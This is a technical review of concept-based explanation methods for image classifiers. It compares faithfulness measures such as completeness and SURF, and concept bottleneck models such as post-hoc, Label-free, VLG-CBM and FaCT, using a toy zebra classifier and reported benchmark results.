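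A different approach is to ask whether the concepts contain enough information to make the prediction at all. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this property *completeness*. Their method, ConceptSHAP, trains a small network with 500 hidden units to turn the concept activations back into the encoder's activations, which then go through the original head. The completeness score is

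(accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of random guessing) / (classifier's accuracy − accuracy of random guessing).

It is 1 if the concepts allow predictions as accurate as the classifier's, and 0 if they are no better than guessing.

Yeh and colleagues use an example to show why concepts have to be judged as a set. In it, a classifier answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is present half of the time, independently of the others. Somebody who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the answer, so the completeness score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. ConceptSHAP divides the score among the concepts with *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory. A concept's share is how much it raises completeness, averaged over every order of adding the concepts. With only two concepts, each gets half of the credit, although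 neither is useful alone.

Completeness depends on accuracy against the true labels, so it doesn't directly test whether the concepts reproduce the classifier's scores or its mistakes. Kůr and colleagues define a version that does, using the smallest error any rule could achieve when predicting the classifier's outputs from the concept activations. In their ResNet-50 test, heads fitted to make this prediction reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the classifier's own head. Most of the error therefore seems to come from information missing from the concepts, unless a much better head exists that the researchers didn't find.

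Neither ICE's measure nor the completeness score uses the importances shown to the user. In the zebra table, stripes add 3 points per unit and grass adds 1. If a programming error swapped these two numbers on the user's screen, the user would be misled about how much each concept counts. Both measures would stay the same, because the activations would still be rebuilt as (3, 4, 1) and the head would still return 10.

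### MCD and HU-MCD: concepts with several directions

ICE and CRAFT represent each concept as one direction. MCD, proposed by Vielhaben and colleagues, allows a concept to have several directions, so that a few concepts can cover more of what the classifier uses. It writes each list of activations as a combination of a few other lists, then groups the lists that can be built from one another. PCA finds the main directions within each group, and together these directions form the concept.

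The concepts usually don't span the full activation space, so MCD collects what they miss in a remainder orthogonal to all of them. If this remainder is counted as an extra concept, the contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from the head's constant.

Vielhaben and colleagues also calculate a completeness score directly from the head, without any images. They split the weights w for a class into a part that the concepts cover and a leftover part w⊥, and define

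η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

In the toy classifier, d1 and d2 miss the part (0.33, −0.33, 0.33) of the zebra weights. Its squared length is 0.33, compared with 5 for the full weights, so η is 0.93.

In their main experiments, the team added concepts only until η reached 0.5. For one photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as a police van, they suggest that the concepts stand for windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building and tyres. The leftover mainly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the police van score. The sum is exact, but it includes this leftover, a part of the activations that nobody has interpreted.

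Grobrügge and colleagues introduced HU-MCD in 2025 to make these concepts easier to recognise. It cuts images into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects, and then groups the regions by their activations. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises HU-MCD for finding mostly coarse concepts such as "airplane tail" and "sky", and for struggling with textures and colours. The criticism comes from a paper proposing a competing SAE-based method, but trouble with textures would matter for zebras, where the most useful concept is probably a texture.

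### SURF: adding up what the user sees

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. A complicated surrogate could score well even if the person couldn't see how the concepts lead to the prediction. They also want the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and the measure to count errors on all classes.

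SURF calculates the score of class c by multiplying each concept's activation by its importance and adding the results:

ŷ(c) = Σₖ αₖ(c) · uₖ(c).

Here uₖ(c) is the activation of the k-th concept for class c, and αₖ(c) is its importance for that class. For the zebra photograph, this gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Swapping the importances lowers it to 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6, so SURF detects the mistake that the reconstruction measures miss.

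The measure then reports two errors. The *score error* is the average absolute difference between the classifier's scores and the surrogate's, over all classes and images. For the *probability error*, softmax turns both sets of scores into probabilities p and p̂, and SURF averages

½ Σ(c) |p(c) − p̂(c)|

over the images. This number lies between 0 and 1 and states how much probability the explanation puts on the wrong classes. If an explanation gives the same scores as the earlier reconstruction (3, 4, 0), with horse one point too low, the score error over the two classes is 0.5. The probability error is 0.15, the gap between 88% and 73%.

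Kumar and Ahuja measure errors in probabilities because these have a common scale, whereas a score error of 2 could be large for one network and small for another. They also measure errors in scores because probabilities hardly change when the explanation is wrong about a class that was already very unlikely.

No one knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so measures of faithfulness are hard to test. Kumar and Ahuja therefore constructed three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of objects in 101 classes. In the perfect explanation, each class has a single concept whose direction and importance come from the head's weights. In the half-random explanation, the directions are the same but the importances are random numbers between 0 and 1. In the fully random explanation, the directions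 are random too. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation zero error, the half-random one more, and the fully random one the most.

| Explanation | Measure | Same top class | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| | ICE's | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| | SURF | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Half random | ConceptSHAP's | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| | ICE's | 100% | 0 | 0 |
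| | SURF | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Fully random | ConceptSHAP's | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |
| | ICE's | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| | SURF | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

Only SURF puts the three explanations in the right order. ICE's measure gives a perfect result even when the importances are random, for the same reason as in the zebra example with the swapped numbers. ConceptSHAP's measure scores the perfect explanation worse than the fully random one, at least for the top class and the probabilities. Kumar and Ahuja consider its learned network, which has about a million adjustable parameters, far too complex. But their set-up may also have put the network at a disadvantage, because they gave it a single number for each class, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it the activations of all the concepts together.

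The half-random row also shows that checking only the top class can mislead. With random importances, the predicted class stays the same for 97.5% of the images, but the probabilities are almost as wrong as with random directions.

However, part of that probability error could come from the scale of the scores. Suppose that one of 101 classes has a score of 10 and the others have 0. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 99.5%. An explanation that makes every score ten times too small still ranks the classes correctly and gets each concept's relative contribution right, but it gives the top class only 2.6%, a probability error of 0.97. A high probability error therefore means that a reader can't recover the probabilities by adding up the concepts, but the explanation may still point to the right concepts.

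### Seven methods under one measure

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. For the SAE this meant a shared dictionary of 505 concepts, of which five could be active at a time. They set the leftover parts of MCD and HU-MCD to zero, since a user couldn't interpret them.

| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
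|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The fully random explanation of the same network has a score error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883, and ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all have a higher score error. Yet ICE's explanations lead to the classifier's own top class for 98.9% of the images, and CRAFT's for 90.6%, compared with 1.3% for random ones. The concepts from ICE and CRAFT clearly contain a great deal of information about the prediction, even though their score errors are large.

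CRAFT's result is probably due partly to its units. Its importances are Sobol indices, which rank concepts and never exceed 1, and Kumar and Ahuja describe no step that converts them into points of class score. In the zebra example the indices are 0.99 and 0.01, so SURF's sum would be 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, although the score is 10 and the concepts rebuild the activations perfectly. For MCD and HU-MCD, the researchers calculated each importance from the head's weights, so it is already in points of class score. It is fair to hold this difference against CRAFT if users are supposed to add up its numbers, but less fair if they only want to know which concept matters most.

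The ranking also changes somewhat with the network, although the SAE had the lowest probability error on all three. On VGG11, an older design, the error was 0.567 for the SAE, 0.616 for ICE and 0.738 for MCD, but ICE matched the top class for 93.7% of the images and the SAE for only 62.4%. On InceptionV3, the error was 0.226 for the SAE, 0.327 for MCD, 0.595 for ICE and 0.652 for CRAFT.

Two other tasks gave similar results. One was to predict yes-or-no attributes of celebrities' faces in CelebA. MCD had the lowest score error at 2.83, followed by the SAE at 3.16 and ICE at 5.55. These three were also the only methods clearly better than chance, with accuracies of 96.6%, 81.9% and 76.1%, compared with 19.6% for CRAFT.

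The other task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph. The network for this task produces negative activations, which ICE and CRAFT cannot handle, so only the SAE and CDISCO could be used. The network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years on average. The SAE's explanations differed from those estimates by 3.67 years on average, which leaves a good deal unexplained, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years.

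Five concepts per class is few compared with the 25 that CRAFT and ACE typically use. When Kumar and Ahuja tried larger numbers on the Caltech-101 task, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, until they levelled off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. HU-MCD was introduced as the more faithful method based on a deletion test, so even the comparison between these two closely related methods depends on the measure used.

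### Why the sums go wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured ICE's relative error only on the true class, using concepts found on images of that class, while SURF covers all classes. SURF's result for ICE therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that ICE's reconstructions improve as concepts are added. Kumar and Ahuja's first explanation for the large errors also concerns this difference. Apart from the SAE and ConceptSHAP, the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, so calculating a fire engine's zebra score with SURF means describing the fire engine with zebra concepts.

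Suppose a photograph of a fire engine has the activations (0, 0, 4) in the toy classifier. Its zebra score is 0. Without negative amounts, the closest match from d1 and d2 is two units of d2, or (0, 2, 2), so the explanation gives the photograph a zebra score of 2 for grass it doesn't contain. With negative amounts, the score would be −1.33, which is also wrong but closer to 0. Kumar and Ahuja likewise expect class-specific concepts to do worse in ICE and CRAFT, where the step from activations to concept amounts isn't linear. MCD and HU-MCD also use class-specific concepts, but they cover more of the activations by using several directions per concept. This makes their explanations more complex than the number of concepts suggests, because one MCD concept can contain many directions, each with its own importance.

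Their second explanation is that most of the methods are not designed to reproduce the class scores. ConceptSHAP targets accuracy, a weaker goal. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the whole score, but only by including a leftover that does not belong in an explanation for users.

Whether it is reasonable to count every class depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks what raised the zebra score doesn't need the zebra concepts to describe fire engines. But if they ask why the classifier chose zebra rather than horse, the explanation must also get the horse score right. Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark doesn't report the score error for the predicted class separately, so it doesn't show how well ICE or CRAFT would do on the first question.

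SURF also applies only to the last layer, because at earlier layers a linear surrogate would be wrong even for a perfect set of concepts. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover CRAFT's sub-concepts. Kumar and Ahuja also didn't include FACE, although it is the method that explicitly fits its concepts to the predictions.

Even a perfect SURF result would not settle how a score divides among concepts or whether people can understand them. Both explanations of the zebra photograph have the right sum, 9 + 1 and 6 + 4, so SURF gives each an error of zero for the zebra score. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's check has one concept per class, copied from the head, so its concept for zebras is just a zebra detector. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF does not measure whether people can understand the concepts and recommend that researchers test this as well.

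Discovery methods are therefore less faithful than their common description as "faithful but unnamed" suggests. On the Caltech-101 ResNet-50, the best five of the seven usually give the same predicted class as the classifier. But none of them lets a reader recover the classifier's probabilities by adding up a handful of concepts, and for several the sum is about as far off as a random one. Methods that provide names may also fail to reproduce the classifier's scores, but comparisons between the two shouldn't treat unnamed concepts as exact.

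## How do concept bottleneck models attach names, and what do they change?

Discovery methods find directions in a trained classifier, which people then name. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is built around concepts named in advance. One of its layers has a single number for each concept, and the model calculates the class scores from those numbers alone. Researchers built such models for faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks trained directly on the classes soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to turn an ordinary neural network into a CBM.

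### Training on annotated concepts

The method needs training images that people have labelled with the class and the value of every concept. Koh and colleagues resize one layer of the network to have one number per concept, and training penalises the network when those numbers differ from the concept labels.

They compared three ways of training the model's two stages, from image to concept scores and from concept scores to prediction. *Independent* training fits the second stage to the annotated concepts, so it never encounters the first stage's mistakes until the model is in use. *Sequential* training fits the first stage and then fits the second to its actual outputs, mistakes included. *Joint* training adjusts both stages together to minimise

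class error + λ × concept error.

If λ is small, the concept scores can drift away from their annotations wherever that helps to predict the class.

One test used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The annotations were noisy, so the team gave every bird of a species the same values by majority vote. In the other test, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The knee column below gives the root mean square error of these grades.

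| Model | Knee grade: error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On the bird photos, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two models' error rates were about 6.5 points higher.

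The standard network has no concept layer, so for the last column the team trained linear classifiers to read the concepts from its activations, much as TCAV does. These classifiers were wrong almost three times as often as the CBMs. Training on concepts therefore changes what the encoder represents, or at least how easily a linear method can read it.

### Correcting a concept

A user can overwrite a concept score in a CBM and see how the prediction changes. In a bottleneck version of the toy classifier, suppose a user notices that the "stripes" in a picture are the shadow of a fence. If they set the 3 units for "stripes" to 0, the zebra score falls from 10 to 1.

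Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated values. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but this required correcting several groups of related concepts. These results are optimistic, as the team acknowledges, because the simulation assumes that the person never misjudges a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

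Correcting concept scores doesn't always help. When the team trained a joint knee model with a very small λ, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error, because the scores no longer matched the concepts well. The independent model benefited most when all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its second stage had learned from true values. A correction changes only a number inside the model, so it shows how the predicted grade depends on the bone-spur score, but not what would happen to the patient's knee if a surgeon removed the spur.

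### Names without annotation

Few datasets have concept annotations, so later concept bottleneck models get their names and labels elsewhere. Most also keep a trained encoder frozen. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) takes the names from a list of concepts and learns a direction for each from a separate, annotated dataset, using the same procedure as TCAV and 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. If the encoder is CLIP's, CLIP's text encoder can turn the word "stripes" directly into a direction. The words then come from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

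The score of a concept with direction v, for an image with activations a, is

(a · v) / |v|².

For the zebra photograph, this formula gives 3.5 for stripes and 2.5 for grass, rather than the 3 and 1 needed to rebuild its activations. The formula scores each concept separately, so the middle activation, which belongs to both directions, counts towards both scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the directions fixed and train a new head on the true class labels. The head is a weighted sum of the concept scores, trained with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

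The text shortcut works only with CLIP's own encoder. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed this restriction in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted any of the resulting phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name or another phrase, or barely present in the training images according to CLIP.

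CLIP scores every training image for each remaining phrase, and a new linear layer learns to produce a similar pattern of scores from the frozen encoder's activations. The similarity measure cubes the standardised scores, so images with a strong response count most. After dropping concepts that the layer can't match well, the team trains a sparse head with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The ImageNet version has 4,505 concepts. The finished model doesn't include CLIP, which only supplies labels during training.

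In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found that such models often predict concepts that aren't in the image, and that language models propose concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music". They keep the language model's list but take the labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around things described in words. A concept counts as present if the detector is confident enough about a box, and they drop concepts that never get one. A new layer learns to predict these yes-or-no labels from the encoder's activations, and a sparse head then learns to predict the classes.

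The detector checks each training image only for the concepts listed for its own class. If "stripes" is on the list for zebras but not for shirts, a striped shirt gets the label "no stripes". The labels therefore depend on the image's class as well as its content.

*Show and Tell* (CVPR 2025) shows where each concept appears in an image. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) also start with a language model's list, but they draw a red circle around one place in a training image and use CLIP to score the marked image against each concept. Repeating this over a grid gives a rough map for every concept. A new layer learns to produce these maps from the frozen encoder's activations, and a sparse head classifies the image from the maps' averages. Each concept in an explanation has its own heatmap, and a user can weaken a concept in one part of the image without changing it elsewhere.

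### What happens to accuracy

The post-hoc and Label-free CBMs both used CLIP's encoder for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. These are the accuracies their creators reported. The "original" is an ordinary linear head trained on the same encoder.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM, concepts from images | 77.7% | 52.0% |
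| Post-hoc CBM, concepts from text | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% |

The concept sets differ in size as well as in the source of their names. On CIFAR-100, there are 170 concepts from images, 527 from text, and 824 in the Label-free CBM.

Oikarinen and colleagues also report a clear lead over the post-hoc CBM on CUB, at 74.3% accuracy compared with about 60%. The comparison is doubtful because both teams say they took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same public collection, yet Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7% accuracy for that network and the post-hoc CBM team reports 61.2%. Each bottleneck loses 2.4 points compared with its own baseline.

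On ImageNet, the Label-free CBM reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original ResNet-50. A sparse head directly on the encoder reached 74.35%, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from using few weights rather than from the named concepts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that eight concepts were enough to match the original model on two skin cancer datasets. On one, the concept model scored 0.947 and the original 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the other, the scores were 0.736 and 0.821, so the claim of a match seems too strong there.

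The two newer methods reportedly bring further gains. Srivastava and colleagues report that VLG-CBM beats earlier methods by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points when the concept budget is limited to five effective concepts. Benou and Riklin Raviv report that their model is more accurate than CBMs that don't locate concepts in the image and, on some tasks, than the original classifier.

### Unnamed residuals

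If the named concepts are not enough for the task, a model can get help from an unnamed *residual*. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this version a hybrid post-hoc CBM, and its class score is

weighted sum of the concept scores + weighted sum of the encoder's activations.

Researchers train the concept part first, then hold it fixed while they fit the second sum, the residual. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that the residual learns the difference between the concept-based prediction and the true label.

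This recovers most of the lost accuracy. With concepts from images, the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%. But part of the score now bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a route prevents clean corrections, because information about a concept can still reach the prediction after a user changes that concept's score. Rocchi and colleagues describe the drawback as less faithfulness "to the bottleneck constraint". Faithfulness here means that everything passes through the named concepts, not that an explanation matches a classifier.

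In its creators' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the residual changed predictions mostly where the concept part was unsure and wrong, which they take as evidence that it intervenes only when necessary. But an increase of 16 percentage points means that the residual changed the prediction for at least 16% of the images, and for those images the named concepts favoured a different class from the one the model predicted.

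The team also tested whether users can still edit such a model. They trained models on images where a class always appeared with a misleading object, such as tables with a dog, and tested them on images without that object. Removing the misleading concept from the class, such as "dog" from "table", and rescaling the other weights raised average accuracy over ten such tasks by 9.3 points without a residual and 5.8 points with one. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar set of tasks, the residual made little difference, with gains of 9.9 points without it and 9.4 points with it.

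### How much of the old classifier remains

CBMs differ in how much of an existing classifier they keep.

| Degree of change | Examples | Encoder | What replaces the old head | Does the whole score pass through named concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained | Original CBM | Trained with the concepts | Concept layer and new head | Yes |
| Encoder kept, head replaced | Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM, *Show and Tell* | Frozen | Concept layer and new head | Yes |
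| Head replaced, residual added | Hybrid post-hoc CBM | Frozen | Concept layer, new head and unnamed residual | No |

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) also builds a post-hoc CBM, but extracts its concepts from the encoder's own representations.

Even a post-hoc CBM explains a new predictor rather than the original classifier. The original classifier calculates h(a), where a is the encoder's activations and h is the old head. In the general form that Schmalwasser and colleagues describe, a post-hoc CBM turns the same activations into concept scores c(a) and applies a new head, h′, giving h′(c(a)). The new heads described above learn from the true labels rather than from the old head's scores, so training does nothing to preserve the original classifier's mistakes. The same is true of a residual trained on the true labels.

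Preferring sparse heads can also change the explanation. Suppose the toy classifier's new concept layer returns the original amounts, 3 units of stripes and 1 of grass for the zebra photograph, and every training photograph has either three times as much stripe as grass or neither. The old head in effect gives 3 points per unit of stripes and 1 per unit of grass. A new head that gives 3.33 points per unit of stripes and nothing for grass produces the same zebra scores with a smaller total weight, so the penalty favours it. The explanation of the zebra photograph's score then changes from 9 + 1 to 10 + 0. The two heads' scores differ only on new kinds of image. For example, an image with 4 units of grass and no stripes gets a zebra score of 4 from the old head and 0 from the new one.

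Two models with similar accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. On ImageNet, the original classifier's accuracy is 76.13% and the Label-free CBM's is 71.95%, so the two could predict the same class for as few as 48% of the images or as many as 96%.

Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one type of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The standard network had a species error of 62.7% and the joint CBM 48.2%, so the CBM relied less on the background. Someone who used the CBM to explain the standard network would therefore underestimate how much that network depends on the background. Koh and colleagues retrained the CBM's encoder in this experiment. With a frozen encoder, the two models would have more in common, but a new head could still use the background differently.

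### If the bottleneck model is the one in use

Supporters of CBMs can reply that none of this matters if people use the CBM itself. Benou and Riklin Raviv argue that CBMs are highly interpretable because their predictions are "directly based on the concepts used to explain them". Oikarinen and colleagues contrast their explanations with methods that only approximate a model. In the terms used for SURF, the model's own head is the surrogate. The contributions and the head's constant add up to the class score, and the faithfulness error is zero without further testing.

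The argument is sound for that model, but it assumes that the owner is willing to replace the old classifier, and that there is either no residual or the explanation counts it as an unnamed contribution. The user also has to see all the contributions, and often doesn't. Benou and Riklin Raviv show only the few largest, and Srivastava and colleagues found that in Label-free CBMs a significant part of the score came from concepts outside the top five. A shortened explanation therefore needs a faithfulness check even if the full sum is exact.

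An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the concept called "stripes" measures stripes, or that its score contains no other information about the class. The sum explains only the step from concepts to class, and the encoder that produces the concept scores is still an unexplained neural network.

### FaCT: traceable concepts without preset names

A model can also be faithful by design without starting from a list of names. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) redesigns the network to make each concept's contribution traceable forwards to the class score and back to the pixels.

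They use *B-cos* networks, which replace the standard layers with ones that are easier to trace. For an input x and a weight list w of length 1, each unit in such a layer calculates

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine similarity and B is a fixed number. Take B = 2, x = (3, 4) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The two lists point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For any given input, the cosine is just a number that scales the weights, which makes the output a weighted sum. A chain of these layers is also a weighted sum for that input, although the weights change from one image to the next.

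FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, inserts a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained B-cos network, whose weights stay fixed. The autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts shared by all classes, and only 8, 16 or 32 can be active at each position. The later layers receive the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. ICE and MCD need a leftover term to account for the full class score, but FaCT discards the leftover before it can affect the prediction, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score. The autoencoder calculates concept activations without adding constants, so each activation is also an exact sum of contributions from the pixels.

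On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. To measure consistency, the team used DINOv2 to check whether the parts of different images that activate a concept resemble each other more than random parts do. In one comparison, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 and the B-cos network's individual activations scored 0.09. In a user study, 38 volunteers also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than individual activations. Showing which pixels contributed raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. But the chart includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the pixel information, and selecting low scores makes some improvement likely by chance.

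The contributions also did well in deletion tests, where removing concepts in order of contribution reduced the class score and accuracy faster than removing them in order of Sobol indices or simple sensitivities. The test is more informative here than on a fixed weighted sum, because removing an input from a B-cos layer also changes the weights. In the example above, the second input contributes 3.2 to the output of 5, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3.92. So a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, even though the contributions sum exactly to the output.

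At one layer, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. The team traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. When those concepts were protected from deletion, FaCT still did better than the other measures, but a concept that is always involved does little to explain why the model chose one class over another.

To get these exact sums, someone with an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to switch to a B-cos network and accept predictions made from rebuilt activations. They would get concepts that the model uses, but the concepts would not have names.

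Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suggest naming concepts afterwards with CLIP-Dissect, a tool that finds the word whose CLIP scores best match a concept's activations. They tried it on a basketball photograph that the model had classified as volleyball, and picked the best of the top three words for each concept. Two concepts that contributed to both classes were named "balls" and "jerseys", which fitted well. Another shared concept, which the researchers describe as limbs, was named "flexible". The concepts that contributed to only one class were named "volleyball" and "basketball", which adds little to the class names.

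## Do concepts in a bottleneck mean what their names say?

In a CBM without a residual, the contributions add up exactly to the class score, whatever the concepts are called. *Leakage* is information about the class that a concept's score carries but the concept's name doesn't cover. For example, a "stripes" score might also rise when a picture shows dry grassland. The head can then use the score to recognise grassland, and the explanation will list that evidence under "stripes".

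### Three false names and a correct score

To show how far this can go, we could take three arbitrary mixtures of the toy classifier's activations, name them "beak", "wheel" and "fur", and train a new head on their scores. For the zebra photograph, with activations (3, 4, 1), the result could look like this.

| Name | Mixture | Score | Weight in the new head | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
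| beak | (1, 0, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| wheel | (0, 1, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| fur | (1, 1, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| all three | | | | 10 |

The new head returns the correct zebra score of 10, and it does so for every other image too. For any activations (a₁, a₂, a₃),

0.5 (a₁ + a₃) − 0.5 (a₂ + a₃) + 1.5 (a₁ + a₂) = 2a₁ + a₂,

which is the old head's formula. With the weights −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the same three concepts give the horse score of 9. This bottleneck model is exactly as accurate as the original classifier, and its contributions add up without error. But its explanation is that the photograph shows a zebra mainly because of its fur and despite its wheels.

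Three independent mixtures contain the same information as three activations, so a trained head can undo the mixing. Two mixtures can be enough if every image is a mixture of d1 and d2. In that case, "beak" and "wheel" alone give the right zebra score with the weights 5 and −2. For example, when "beak" is 4 and "wheel" is 5, the score is 5 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 10. The activations (3, 5, 1) are not a mixture of d1 and d2, and for them this head returns 8 instead of 11.

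Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It needs three assumptions:

- The activations always lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, where m can be much smaller than the number of activations.
- The original head is a weighted sum, followed by softmax.
- There are at least m concepts, and each is a mixture whose coefficients are independent random numbers from a normal distribution.

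With probability 1, there is then a new head that reproduces the original predictions exactly on every image. If the columns of U span the subspace, P holds the random coefficients and W holds the old head's weights, the new weights are

W U (PU)⁺,

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU.

Real activations are unlikely to lie in a perfectly flat subspace, and many researchers think they lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem under which random mixtures approximately preserve the distances between activations. The number of mixtures required grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with the number of activations. Undoing the mixing for a curved surface may take a more complicated head than a weighted sum. The exact result also shows only that a suitable head exists, and training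 might not find it, especially with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

### Random concepts on real images

Schmalwasser and colleagues built post-hoc CBMs with random concepts. They kept CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder frozen, replaced the concept layer with random mixtures, and trained only a linear head with the usual sparsity penalty. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Models with real concept lists, taken from Broden (a dataset with concept annotations), ConceptNet and GPT-3, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random concepts.

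The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, the CUB birds and a synthetic dataset. The team also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the encoder's activations from the random scores. The decoder's error fell as the number of concepts grew, as expected if the head succeeds by undoing the mixing.

A layer of perfect concept detectors could reach the same accuracy as a random one, so accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts in a published model are meaningful. The same problem casts doubt on some comparisons between CBMs. In the CIFAR-100 results reported earlier, the models with more concepts were also more accurate, and some of that improvement could come from having more concepts rather than better ones.

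### Taking the names literally

Testing directly whether concepts match their names requires images whose concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. Each image in the task showed one object, and there were 36 classes.

Each concept layer had two heads. The *trained head* learned from the class labels in the usual way. The *oracle head* applied the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, so it used the "red" score only as evidence of red. If a concept layer works with the trained head but not with the oracle head, its scores contain enough information to identify the class but don't measure the concepts they are named after.

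| Source of the concept layer's training | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, images like those in the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Post-hoc CBM, several objects that all have the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Post-hoc CBM, several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Post-hoc CBM, abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
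| Label-free CBM, true labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free CBM, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy barely distinguishes the eight models. With the oracle head, accuracy drops to 21% for the model that learned its concepts from abstract patterns and to 4% for VLG-CBM, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

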